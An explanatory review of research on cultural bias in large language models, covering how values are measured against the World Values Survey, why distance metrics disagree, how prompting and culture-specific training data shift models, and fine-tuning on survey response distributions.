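# Reducing cultural bias in language models with culture-specific training data and feedback from many countries

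## What is cultural bias in a language model, and how is it measured?

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to continue a piece of writing or answer a question. Such a model is culturally biased if, on questions where societies disagree, its answers are systematically closer to the values of some societies than to those of others. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) compared the answers of five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, with nationally representative surveys and found that all five models' answers resembled those from English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

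Researchers have pursued two main remedies for cultural bias. One is to train a model on material from a particular culture, such as local text, survey answers or invented conversations, sometimes with enough material to build a separate model for one country or region. The other is to collect human feedback from people in many countries and use it to shape the model's responses. Judging either remedy requires measuring how much a model differs culturally from a society and how much that difference has changed, and the usual measures disagree more than one might expect.

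### Where culture enters during training

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most data. The model learns to predict each next piece of text in a huge corpus, and so absorbs the facts, habits and opinions of the people who wrote it, especially those who wrote the most. Some regions contribute far more than others. *Towards culturally-appropriate AI for health in the majority world* cites a survey of more than 1,800 datasets by the Data Provenance Initiative, a research group that traces where training data come from. The vast majority of the datasets came from Europe and North America, followed by East Asia, and fewer than 0.2 per cent came from African and South American creators.

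In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on a much smaller set of example answers, which it learns to imitate. The people who write the examples decide what a good answer sounds like, including whether career advice should mention parents' wishes.

Preference data come next. A rater sees two or more candidate responses to the same prompt and chooses between them or scores them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer uses these records to train a reward model, which scores responses, and then trains the language model to produce responses that score highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the records, making the chosen responses more likely relative to the rejected ones. Raters' choices can reflect their culture, but a cultural perspective can be lost before rating begins,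 because nobody can choose an answer that none of the candidate responses contains. Cultural differences can also be lost in training. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, argue that preference-based methods aim at an average preference and treat the variation among people as noise.

One early experiment suggests that raters may not cause most of the bias. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, studied a model from the AI company Anthropic that was pretrained mostly on English data and given feedback mainly by North Americans. Its answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. When the researchers varied the amount of RLHF, they found no strong effect on whose opinions the model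 resembled.

### Knowledge, practices and values

"Cultural alignment" covers at least three things. Cultural knowledge consists of facts, such as when a festival falls or what a proverb means. Everyday practices are things people do, often without writing them down, such as how many times a guest should refuse food before accepting it. Values are what people consider important or right, such as whether a child should learn obedience or independence.

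A model can improve on one of these without improving on another, or while getting worse on it. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, describes work by Adilazuarda and colleagues in which training on survey answers could undermine a model's factual knowledge. Models can also be better at recognising how a value applies than at acting on it. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) asked models to select the action that best reflects a given value, and then to act as someone who holds that value. Performance was lower in the role-play version, by up to 6.6 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The title of *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) describes a related failure.

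Most measurement concerns values, largely because social scientists had already spent decades asking people about them in a standard form.

### The surveys behind the measurements

The usual human benchmark is the World Values Survey (WVS), which has run in waves since 1981. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) reports that the latest wave covers 66 countries and regions, with more than 1,000 respondents in each, and that the organisers translate the questionnaire into every language spoken as a first language by at least 15 per cent of a country's population. The questions cover religion, family, work, trust in institutions, migration and democracy.

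Durmus and colleagues built the GlobalOpinionQA dataset from 353 WVS questions and 2,203 questions from the Global Attitudes surveys of the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Each of its 2,556 items contains a multiple-choice question and the share of respondents in each country who picked each option. One question is whether employers should give priority to citizens over immigrants when jobs are scarce.

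Other researchers reduce a subset of WVS answers to a position on a map with two axes, the Inglehart–Welzel dimensions. The first runs from traditional to secular-rational values. *Exploring the Unknown* (2011) describes traditional societies as stressing parent–child ties, deference to authority and national pride, and rejecting divorce, abortion, euthanasia and suicide. Secular-rational societies tend to have the opposite preferences on all of these. The second axis runs from survival to self-expression values, and the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) explains it as how far individuals plan their lives independently of obligations to kin.

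The map plots each country using only two averages, so it is easy to read too much into it. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) defends the map because similar structures have appeared over time and in independent studies. However, Alemán and Woods argued in 2016 that WVS value scales do not measure the same thing everywhere, and that comparisons are unreliable outside advanced post-industrial democracies. The map's makers also describe the drift of populations towards secular and self-expressive values as moral progress, whereas a researcher looking for bias would count a model's position in that corner of the map as distance from most of the world.

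### Comparing a model with a country

To compare a model with a country, researchers start with the percentage of the country's respondents who chose each answer to a question. They then need matching percentages for the model. Durmus and colleagues used the probability that the model assigned to each answer. Libovický ran the questionnaire many times and counted the answers. Liu and colleagues instructed the model to write out percentages. Researchers then calculate the distance between the two sets of percentages and average it over all the questions.

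Suppose people in a country answer a question with three ordered options, and their answers split 60, 30 and 10 per cent. One model's answers split 20, 50 and 30 per cent. Another model always gives the country's most popular answer.

| | Option A | Option B | Option C | Total variation distance | Normalised Wasserstein distance | Jensen–Shannon distance | Majority answer right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
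| Country | 60% | 30% | 10% | – | – | – | – |
| Spread-out model | 20% | 50% | 30% | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.36 | No |
| Single-answer model | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.49 | Yes |

Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences. For the spread-out model that is half of 0.40 + 0.20 + 0.20, and for the single-answer model half of 0.40 + 0.30 + 0.10, so both are 0.40 from the country. Wasserstein distance also counts how far along the scale an answer would have to move. Matching the single-answer model to the country means moving 0.30 by one step and 0.10 by two. That totals 0.50, or 0.25 when divided by the longest possible move of two steps. The same calculation gives 0.30 for the spread-out model, so the single-answer model is closer. Jensen–Shannon distance (here with logarithms to base 2) compares each list with the average of the two. It increases when a model gives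 no weight to answers that many people give, and it ranks the spread-out model as closer.

Depending on the formula, the two models tie or either one wins. If the score measures agreement with the majority, the single-answer model scores perfectly, even though it never reflects the views of the other 40 per cent of the population.

Which error matters depends on the target. Sorensen and colleagues define two targets, which they call steerable and distributional "pluralism" and others call steerable and distributional "alignment". A model has steerable alignment if, given a question and an attribute such as a culture, its response faithfully reflects that attribute. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists alignment to particular cultures as a popular use of this idea. A model has distributional alignment with a population if it is as likely to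 give each answer as that population is.

Steering a model requires someone to decide which attributes are acceptable, and using a broad label like a nationality encourages stereotypes. Matching a distribution of opinions means reproducing harmful opinions as often as people hold them. It also requires a reference population, and a general assistant with users everywhere has no obvious one. One task can also involve both targets. For example, a model told to answer for Egypt should arguably reproduce the disagreement among Egyptians.

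### How current models score, and what a prompt can do

Cultural prompting, which means telling the model in the prompt to answer as a person from a given country, is the cheapest remedy because it needs no training. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) compares it with pretraining for a specific culture and changing the language of the prompt, and calls it the simple solution. Tao and colleagues found that it brought the answers of GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o closer to the survey data for 71 to 81 per cent of countries and territories. A training method has to do better than this to justify its cost.

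In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, presented in July 2026, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues put 101 WVS-derived questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B for 13 language-country pairs, such as Arabic in Jordan and Hindi in India. They treated each model's answer to the question in English with nothing added as its default, and measured how far that default was from the human answers. Then they tried four changes: asking in the local language, adding that the user comes from the country, asking the model to answer as if it came from there, and asking it to predict how someone from there would answer.

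| Model | Default distance | Local language only | User's country stated | Answer as if from the country | Predict someone from the country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.343 | −0.005 | +0.007 | +0.031 | +0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.312 | −0.010 | +0.018 | +0.019 | +0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.366 | +0.012 | +0.038 | +0.059 | +0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.317 | −0.034 | −0.007 | +0.020 | +0.034 |

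The last four columns show how far each model moved towards the country's answers, so a minus sign means that it moved away. The default distance varies slightly with which questions a model answered, and the table gives the value that matches the last column. Prediction worked best, or tied for best, in every model. It removed about a fifth of the default distance for GPT-5.4 and Gemini, a tenth for Qwen and 6 per cent for Claude. The figure for Gemini somewhat overstates its improvement, since Gemini gave a usable answer only 79 per cent of the time in that condition.

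The gains were also uneven. The prompts helped most on religion and for countries that differ sharply and visibly from the English-speaking default, such as Jordan, Egypt, India and China. They helped little for Great Britain, Canada and the United States, and Qwen's answers moved away from those of all three countries. The clearest failure was on trust in institutions. When told to predict Indians' answers, GPT-5.4 greatly overstated their trust, and it missed the unusually high trust that Chinese respondents report. The models seem to capture large differences between societies but do poorly on detail.

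The study's 21,008 answers work out to exactly one for each combination of four models, four prompts, 13 pairings and 101 questions. A single answer cannot match the spread of answers within a country. In the worked example above, even the best possible single answer is 0.25 from the country by the Wasserstein measure. Some of the default distance would therefore remain whatever the prompt or training. The distances are evidence of how well a model can be steered to a country's typical answer, but hardly any evidence of distributional alignment.

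Liu and colleagues had models write out percentages for 144 WVS questions and got much smaller distances. GPT-5 scored 0.862 on average across countries, where 1 is a perfect match, so its distance was about 0.14. Countries still ranked in the familiar order. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, scored 0.897 for the United States and 0.895 for Chile but 0.786 for Egypt and 0.788 for Myanmar, and it was not especially close to China. Prompting also had a larger effect than in the earlier study. Telling GPT-5 to answer as a Chinese person raised its score for China from 0.835 to 0.895, which removes over a third of the remaining distance. The two studies used different questions and countries, so the comparison is loose, but much of the contrast probably comes from asking for a distribution instead of one answer.

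The two studies also conflict on whether prompting a model in the survey's own language helps. Liu and colleagues found that it did in over 82 per cent of 240 comparisons, though many of these combined it with another kind of prompt. Wedgwood and colleagues found that changing the language alone had almost no effect or made results worse. Durmus and colleagues had earlier found no benefit from prompting in Russian, Chinese or Turkish. On balance, changing the language seems useful when the prompt also names a country, but unreliable as a substitute for naming one.

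A prompt can also overshoot, leading the model to reflect a country's reputation rather than its people's views. By default, the Anthropic model of 2023 called sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable 0.8 per cent of the time, compared with about 31 per cent of Russian respondents. When Durmus and colleagues asked it how someone from Russia would answer, it chose "morally unacceptable" 73.9 per cent of the time. It chose "morally acceptable" 0.5 per cent of the time, compared with 42.1 per cent of Russians.

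Putting real survey data in the prompt takes somewhat more effort. In *Self-Alignment*, Choenni and Shutova (2025) placed five survey questions, with the target country's majority answers, before the question they were testing. With Llama 3 8B, a small open model, and the United States as the target, this improved results on 73 per cent of the items where the model had not already scored perfectly. They measured only agreement with the majority, so the method could earn a perfect score by making the model always give the majority answer, like the single-answer model in the example.

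### Do survey answers predict behaviour?

People ask chatbots for things like a wedding speech or advice on whether to move in with an elderly parent. A survey score is useful to the extent that it helps predict how a model responds to everyday requests like these.

The score also depends on settings that have nothing to do with culture. Libovický asked a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model the same WVS questions with two sampling settings, letting it reason before answering each time. With ordinary random sampling, the mean squared difference between its answers and Americans' was 0.022, similar to the difference between two Western countries. When the model always chose the most likely next word, the difference was 0.188, well above the 0.069 between Germany and Iran. The models in this test were small, and larger ones may give more stable scores.

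The same experiment showed that a model can match a country's average answers even when the correlations between its answers are unlike those of any country studied. Among people, for example, someone who wants a larger role for religion is also more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický measured how strongly each pair of answers correlated across people and across repeated runs of a model, then compared the two patterns. The distance between any two of the human populations he studied was 0.64 to 0.95. For the Mistral run that closely matched American averages, it was 1.62.

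*Knowing But Not Doing* compared scores on a standard value questionnaire with choices in concrete scenarios, and found a correlation of only 0.3 for models and 0.4 for people. Stated values are therefore a poor guide to choices, and slightly poorer in models. The human survey answers used as a benchmark for models have the same weakness. In the Sri Lankan survey behind *LKValues* (2026), many respondents called "political freedom" not very important when asked directly, but endorsed it more strongly when it came up inside a situation. The researchers suspect that people were unfamiliar with the term and did not reject the value.

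Many researchers have therefore switched to scenarios. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) observes that models often give neutral or cautious answers to direct questions. It turns a question about the importance of religion into a decision about workplace policy, where the model must choose one of two options. Pourdavood (2026), in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, gave Claude Sonnet 55 World Values Survey items, both as survey questions and as requests for advice.

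Researchers can also study how models respond in real conversations. The Decoder describes an Anthropic study of 309,815 anonymised conversations from May 2026, which found that the values Claude expressed varied with the model version and the language. However, the study used Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from the family being studied, to label those values.

Survey scores are still somewhat informative. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports a stable core of values in advanced models across a large set of queries, but also says that no single fixed profile describes a model accurately. A large survey gap therefore probably reflects something real about the model, but a small improvement on the same survey after training or prompting may not show up anywhere else.

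Another concern is that current models may have memorised the WVS questions and published results, which Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) consider highly likely in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*. If so, a model that predicts Jordanians' answers well may be repeating those results, which would be of little help with questions that aren't in the survey.

### Is a country a fair stand-in for a culture?

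Partly to avoid that problem, Wightman and colleagues used the European Social Survey, with 50,116 respondents in 29 European countries and Israel. In work dated August 2026, they asked ten commercial models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4, each of the survey's value questions 20 times and took each model's most frequent answer. They then gave every respondent a score between 0 and 1 for closeness to each model, which allowed them to examine which people within a country the models resemble.

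The models resemble better-off people more closely, with scores rising with education, income and financial security. The largest gap within any social factor was in religion, where Protestants scored 0.051 above Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians. The gap between countries was larger, with Sweden, the highest-scoring country, 0.090 above Bulgaria, the lowest. These differences between countries barely shrank when the researchers reweighted each national sample to the same social make-up, so factors such as the share of graduates do not explain them.

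Country alone explained between 7 and 28 per cent of the variation in individual scores, depending on the model, which was at least as much as 15 social factors explained together. Country and social factors combined explained between 28 and 43 per cent. More than half of the variation in how close individual Europeans are to a model therefore remains unexplained, and a model adjusted to "Bulgarian values" would still fit many Bulgarians badly.

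The answer also depends on what counts as a value. On a subset of 21 questions about abstract personal values, such as how similar one is to a person who values tradition, country explained far less of the variation for most of the models. Concrete opinions on politics and policy seem to follow national borders more closely. This matches an older disagreement among social scientists, which the same researchers summarise. Fischer and Schwartz hold that values vary much more within countries than between them, while Akaliyski and colleagues defend nations as cultural units in their own right.

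Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large came closest to respondents on average in this study, but they are also the two models that tend to pick the middle of the scale. Because a middle answer is never very far from any respondent's answer, this tendency may explain some of their apparent closeness to Europeans.

A national average also doesn't show how much people in a country agree with one another. *Carefully Considering Culture* (Pothugunta and Lalor, 2026) used a method from anthropology to look for consensus, and for more than one culture within a country, in WVS data from ten countries. Models' answers often showed either no coherent consensus or one much more rigid than the human consensus.

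People in the same country may also disagree about how much cultural fit they want from a model. For the dataset *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (October 2026), researchers asked people how necessary cultural alignment is in each kind of use, including small talk. Possible answers included "not necessary at all". They also asked whether such alignment would change how people use a model where values are at stake.

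## Does more text from a culture make a model fit that culture?

Text from a culture can teach a model a lot about that culture. Its effect on the values the model expresses is weaker and harder to predict, because text in the right language may not be about the place, or may describe it without taking a position.

### How much training data is about culture?

In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) at Cohere Labs, the research arm of the AI company Cohere, tried to measure how much cultural material models' training data contains. They used Cohere's Command-A model to label 5.6 million examples from ten public datasets. The model gave each example a subject, a place and a label for culture, and in most of the datasets it also gave a task.

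The culture labels distinguish four kinds of content. Asking which public habits are unusual in the Netherlands counts as knowledge. Asking for a formal email to a boss in Korea counts as "dynamics" (behaviour that depends on the situation). The other two kinds are preferences (moral, social or political attitudes) and bias (stereotypes). A further label covers passing references, such as the cost of a wedding in rupees. Language alone doesn't count, so the prompt "Talk in Korean" gets the no-culture label.

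| Dataset | Use | Examples labelled | Share with cultural content |
|---|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | Pretraining | 860,000 | 65.0% |
| Dolci | Supervised fine-tuning | 1.51 million | 12.1% |
| UltraFeedback | Preference data | 61,900 | 17.9% |
| OpenThoughts | Fine-tuning for reasoning | 110,000 | 0.8% |
| Aya | Supervised fine-tuning | 134,000 | 68.0% |
| PRISM | Preference data | 8,010 | 50.3% |

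The "funnel" is the fall from 65 per cent in pretraining to less than 1 per cent in the reasoning data, which is nearly nine-tenths mathematics. In two exceptions, Aya and PRISM, contributors from a wide range of backgrounds wrote the prompts.

These percentages are less precise than their decimals imply. To check the labels, three native speakers of each of six languages labelled 100 prompts, with Chinese checked in both Simplified and Traditional script. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On the culture label, alpha ranged from 0.24 in French to 0.57 in Korean between people, and from 0.11 in Traditional Chinese to 0.61 in Hindi between Command-A and the human majority. Some of the disagreement was about which kind of culture a prompt contained, which wouldn't affect the shares in the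 table. People agreed much more about places than about culture.

The 65 per cent figure also depends on the sampling. Sahu and colleagues took 100,000 English documents from CulturaX and 10,000 from each other language, so the share in the whole corpus is different. They also left out the code and tool-use parts of Dolci, so its true share is probably lower.

A more serious problem is that they labelled whole documents in the pretraining data but only the user's side of everything else. They reasoned that any adequate response to a cultural prompt will also be cultural, and they describe the result as an optimistic estimate. But a long document is more likely to contain a cultural reference than a short prompt, so part of the fall comes from this difference in what was labelled. The method can also miss cultural content. For example, a prompt asking whether to move out at eighteen names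 no place and might well be labelled as having no cultural content, but an example answer to it teaches the model a view of family life.

Sahu and colleagues write that the preference data (UltraFeedback) contain even smaller amounts of cultural material than the fine-tuning data (Dolci). UltraFeedback does have fewer cultural examples, about 11,000 against about 182,000 in Dolci, but they make up a larger share of the dataset, which is why the claim seems to contradict the paper's table. UltraFeedback has the lower share in seven of the eleven subject areas, including the humanities and arts (36 per cent, against 49 in Dolci). Dolci's overall share is lower because mathematics makes up 42 per cent of Dolci and only 4 per cent of UltraFeedback.

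The researchers also attribute the funnel as a whole mainly to the growing weight of mathematics, code and science, but this can't fully explain it. If Dolci had CulturaX's mix of subjects but kept its own cultural share within each subject, its total would be about 26 per cent, still well short of 65. The effect of the drop on a model is also unclear. Sahu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much cultural data a model needs, or how much it later forgets of what it learned in pretraining.

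### More languages, more places

Sahu and colleagues tested how adding languages changes a dataset. They started with English and added the other languages one at a time, from largest to smallest. The number of different places in the cultural examples kept rising, but the share of examples that were cultural soon levelled off.

Ethiopia accounts for 73 per cent of the Amharic cultural examples that have a place label, so adding Amharic text to a dataset adds coverage of Ethiopia. The share of cultural examples depends on what kind of text the dataset contains, and translating a mathematics problem into Amharic doesn't make it cultural. Dolci covers 114 languages, but 12 per cent of its examples are cultural, compared with 50 per cent in PRISM, which covers 11 languages.

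Added text also covers places very unevenly. Brazil accounts for 74 per cent of the Portuguese examples and Portugal for 11 per cent. Spain accounts for 32 per cent of the Spanish examples, more than twice Mexico's share, so a developer who adds Spanish text to serve Colombians is mostly adding text about other countries. The 50 most common places in the CulturaX sample include only one in Africa and one in South America.

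Models show the same loose connection between language and culture. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale, 2025) studied three of Google's Gemma models and three OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o, all now several generations old. It asked each model, in English, Danish, Dutch or Portuguese, to imagine how random people would respond to a topic such as abortion. The prompts did not name a country. The study compared the proportion of imagined responses in favour with WVS data.

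Gemma models that were more skilled in a language also fitted the survey more closely, in all four languages. Among the OpenAI models, this pattern was clear only in English, and in Dutch the more skilled models fitted worse. Five of the six models were closer to American values than to Dutch ones when answering in Dutch, but none showed this bias in Portuguese. How consistently a model answered the same question predicted its fit better than its language skill did, so some of the apparent progress may just be less random variation in the answers.

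Later work reached a similar conclusion. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) compared American and Chinese models and found that each group reflected the values of the country where it was developed. Changing the language of the prompt generally made no statistically significant difference.

Even when changing the prompt language improves a model's answers, the improvement may not come from cultural knowledge. In *Cultural (In)Competence* (October 2026), Spliethöver, Lötfering and colleagues asked models whether people in the United States, the Netherlands or China would recognise a given statement as a stereotype. Prompts in a language other than the country's own worked better in 9 of 12 combinations of model and country. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model correctly rejected 21 per cent of the statements that are not recognised stereotypes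 in the United States when prompted in English, and 42 per cent when prompted in Chinese. Chinese prompts are unlikely to call up knowledge of America, and a likelier explanation is that the model was less inclined to call everything a stereotype in Chinese.

### Training on the cultural examples

Sahu and colleagues also used their labels to train models. They worked with Tiny Aya, a small multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters. They translated 50,000 English prompts from Dolci into 66 other languages to make a dataset of 3.1 million examples.

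In the first experiment, they trained the finished chat model further on only the 15 per cent of examples with cultural content. In the second, they fine-tuned the pretrained model on the full dataset, once without labels and once with labels for subject, task, culture, place and language added to the end of each prompt and the start of each response. They deleted many of these labels at random so that the model would learn to handle prompts without them.

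| Test (per cent correct) | Chat model | Change after training on cultural examples | Pretrained model after the full dataset | Change from adding labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NormAd: is this behaviour acceptable in a given country? | 70.8 | +0.2 | 65.4 | +8.0 |
| BLEnD: cultural knowledge | 32.8 | −0.8 | 30.0 | −1.0 |
| BBQ: social stereotypes | 67.0 | 0.0 | 41.3 | +6.0 |
| MGSM: school mathematics | 60.1 | −5.0 | 55.1 | 0.0 |
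| Global MMLU: general knowledge | 53.5 | −1.6 | 44.9 | +2.3 |

Training on the cultural examples alone barely improved the model's results on culture and lowered its mathematics score by five points. Much of this is probably because the examples began as English prompts, and translating a prompt into Amharic adds no information about Ethiopia. On BLEnD questions in the local language, the model's score for the United States rose from 64 to 67 per cent, while its score for Ethiopia stayed at about 12. Sahu and colleagues suspect that material written or selected for its cultural content would work better than examples filtered from a general dataset.

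Adding labels looks more promising, with an eight-point gain on NormAd and no loss on the general tests. But the gain depends on how the model answers. When the models reasoned step by step before answering in the various languages, the one trained with labels scored 64.7 per cent on NormAd, against 68.6 per cent for the one trained without them. Each figure comes from a single run. The labels also covered subject and task, so the experiment can't show that the cultural labels caused the gain. BLEnD scores fell slightly, which suggests that labels may help a model use what it has learned but don't add to it. None of the five tests compares a model's values with survey results from any population.

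### The same sentences in different languages

*The Echoes of Multilinguality* (Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova, 2024) mainly used the smallest version of mT5, a multilingual model with 300 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The model was trained further on 2,000 or 10,000 sentences from Wikipedia, the Bible or the Quran, in Farsi, Korean, Hindi or Russian. Within each source, the sentences were translations of one another, so the language could vary while the content stayed the same. The study also tried English news articles from the New Yorker, Reuters and Fox News.

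To measure values, they turned WVS questions into 237 fill-in-the-blank statements in 13 languages. In "It is ___ to do interesting work", the model had to choose between "important" and "unimportant". Its probabilities for all 237 statements formed a profile for each language, which they could correlate with a country's survey results.

Training on just 2,000 sentences changed between 7 and 35 per cent of answers when the text came from Wikipedia or news, and between 9 and 43 per cent when it came from the religious texts. The researchers conclude that the meaning of the text may not be the main cause of these changes. Reuters, which they had chosen as the politically neutral source, tended to change more answers than the New Yorker or Fox News. Only 14 per cent of the changes appeared with just one of the four training languages. When two languages produced the same change, fewer than 5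 per cent of the training sentences that most influenced it were translations of each other.

After training on the Bible or the Quran, answers moved towards the survey data somewhat more often than away from it. Choenni and colleagues compared answers in each of the 13 languages with survey results from Germany, Pakistan, Serbia and Vietnam after training on each text. The correlation rose in 55 of the 104 comparisons and fell in 43. They say that the answers mostly moved towards the survey data, though the correlations remained low, but these figures support a weaker claim. For answers in German, the correlation with German survey results rose by 0.11 after the Bible and 0.18 after the Quran. Answers in Urdu, Serbian and Vietnamese moved away from the results for Pakistan, Serbia and Vietnam, and the Vietnamese answers moved towards Germany's.

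The experiment didn't train the model on a culture's own writing, since a Korean translation of the Bible doesn't record what Koreans think. The researchers also didn't compare the model with South Korea or Iran, the countries that match two of the training languages. The experiment does show that further training can change a model's stated values without moving them towards those of any particular culture. A change in survey answers after training on local text is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned local values.

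### Knowledge follows the text, values follow the positions in it

The evidence that more local text helps is strongest for cultural knowledge. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (Takase and Honda, 2026) compared models trained on different amounts of Japanese text. After other developers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model further on Japanese text, its score rose from 31 to 58 per cent on one test of Japanese cultural knowledge and from 28 to 66 per cent on another.

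Across the models, scores rose roughly with the logarithm of the computation used to train on Japanese, so each doubling added about the same number of points. The fit was loose (R² = 0.57). Computation used to train on other languages didn't seem to help. This agrees with *CultureScope* (2025), which tested models on Spanish and Chinese cultures and found that performance depended on cultural knowledge, not on knowledge of the language alone.

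Fine-tuning text is less dependable. Spliethöver and colleagues fine-tuned models on 10,000 to 200,000 Dutch or English conversations, and the models did not get steadily better at recognising local stereotypes as the number of conversations increased. The Dutch conversations recreated machine-written English ones, so they may have contained little about Dutch life. *The Role of Dataset Linguistic Structure in the Cultural Awareness* (2026) looked for measurable properties of Arabic, Chinese and Japanese fine-tuning text that are associated with better cultural performance. These properties differed between languages and between model families.

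Fine-tuning can change a model's values. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same pretrained models on two popular datasets, neither designed to teach values. WildChat contains real conversations with an OpenAI chatbot that tended to stay neutral, and Alpaca contains machine-written instructions and responses. On questions about immigration, WildChat made a 3-billion-parameter Llama model 38 percentage points more likely to give a neutral response. Alpaca barely changed that likelihood but made the model 15 points more likely to support immigration. These shifts match the datasets, since 72 per cent of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67 per cent of the Alpaca ones were supportive.

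The positions taken in the example answers made the difference, and labels on prompts don't record them. The same researchers found that training on UltraFeedback mostly preserved the positions a model had after fine-tuning, because the chosen and rejected responses usually take the same side. There were exceptions, such as a rise of as much as 27 points in support on climate change with one training method. UltraFeedback's cultural share of 18 per cent is therefore a poor guide to the values it teaches. A collection of Korean recipes, festival guides and news reports could likewise teach a model a great deal about Korea while barely affecting its advice on elderly parents.

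A model's values shift much more predictably when its training data contain explicit opinions. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on survey answers from pairs of American groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, and varied each group's share from 0 to 100 per cent. When the models answered directly, they became more one-sided than their training data on the questions the data covered. On other questions, they moved in the same direction but by less.

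## Does fine-tuning on survey answers give a model a country's values?

Surveys are a natural choice of training data for values because they record opinions explicitly. Fine-tuning on a country's survey answers does bring a model's answers closer to that country's. But much of the gain seems to have little to do with the country, and some methods achieve it by underrepresenting people who disagree with the majority.

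### One typical answer per culture

*CultureLLM* (Li, Sitaram and colleagues, 2024) started with 50 WVS questions on seven topics, including migration, security and religion. It defined nine cultures by language and gave each culture one answer per question. It averaged the answers from Jordan and Iraq for Arabic, and those from Mexico and Argentina for Spanish. On whether men make better political leaders than women, the Arabic answer was "strongly agree" and the English one, representing the United States, was "disagree".

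Fifty examples are too few to train on, so the researchers used GPT-4 to reword each question. They kept a rewording only if its meaning was close enough to the original, as measured with another language model, BERT. They then replaced some words with synonyms from GPT-4 and filtered the results again. With their settings, this produced ten new versions of each question, or 500 per culture, each with the original answer.

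Some odd rewordings passed the filter. For example, the paper presents a goal "to bring vanity to my parents" as equivalent to the original statement about making one's parents proud, but someone could easily agree with the original and reject the rewording. Still, a check with 50 people found that the rewordings generally kept their meaning.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on these examples for about $6 per model. They made one model for each culture and a combined model, in which an instruction such as "You are an Arabic chatbot that knows Arabic very well" indicated the culture. All the training questions were in English.

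The main tests were 59 datasets in the nine languages, mostly yes-or-no tasks such as deciding whether a message is offensive, hateful or spam. The culture-specific models beat the original GPT-3.5 by 8.1 per cent on average and Google's Gemini Pro by 9.5 per cent, and did about as well as GPT-4. All of these models are now several generations old. The tests were independent of the WVS answers used for training, which counts in the method's favour, but a model that is better at spotting offensive Arabic hasn't necessarily moved towards the values of Jordanians and Iraqis.

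### Training on the whole distribution

In the earlier example, a country's answers split 60, 30 and 10 per cent. Training on the typical answer pushes a model towards always choosing the first option. In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained instead on the percentage of people who chose each option.

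Their prompt asks how someone from a given country would answer a question, lists the options as A, B, C and so on, and stops just before the answer. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability. The researchers took the probabilities of the option letters and rescaled them to add up to 1. They then trained the model to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence between these probabilities and the survey results:

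Loss = Σᵢ hᵢ × ln(hᵢ / mᵢ)

Here hᵢ is the share of the country's respondents who chose option i, and mᵢ is the model's probability for that option. The loss is zero when the two match for every option, and it grows quickly when the model gives almost no probability to an answer that many people chose. For the 60–30–10 country, a model that assigns probabilities of 20–50–30 has a loss of 0.40, while one that assigns 98–1–1 has a loss of 0.96.

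CultureLLM drops everyone who disagrees with the typical answer, and also the differences between countries that share a language. The method of Cao and colleagues keeps the disagreement but doesn't link each person's answers across questions. It records that 30 per cent of a country chose one answer to a question and 40 per cent chose an answer to another question, but not how many people chose both, so it can't teach a model which opinions go together. It also trains the model to produce only a single letter, with no reasons or advice.

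### New countries and new questions

Cao and colleagues fine-tuned seven open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on 150 World Values Survey questions in 46 countries. They held back eight African countries, eleven medium-income countries (some of them also in the African group), and a set of questions on other topics, so they could test each model on new countries, new questions, or both.

The table shows results before and after training for one model from each of the three families. A score of 1 is a perfect match. Where a column covers both groups of new countries, the figure is the average of the two.

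| Model | New countries, familiar questions | Familiar countries, new questions | New countries, new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.5 13B | 0.768 → 0.876 | 0.738 → 0.781 | 0.748 → 0.781 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.654 → 0.886 | 0.585 → 0.777 | 0.587 → 0.784 |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 32B | 0.689 → 0.826 | 0.658 → 0.800 | 0.734 → 0.831 |

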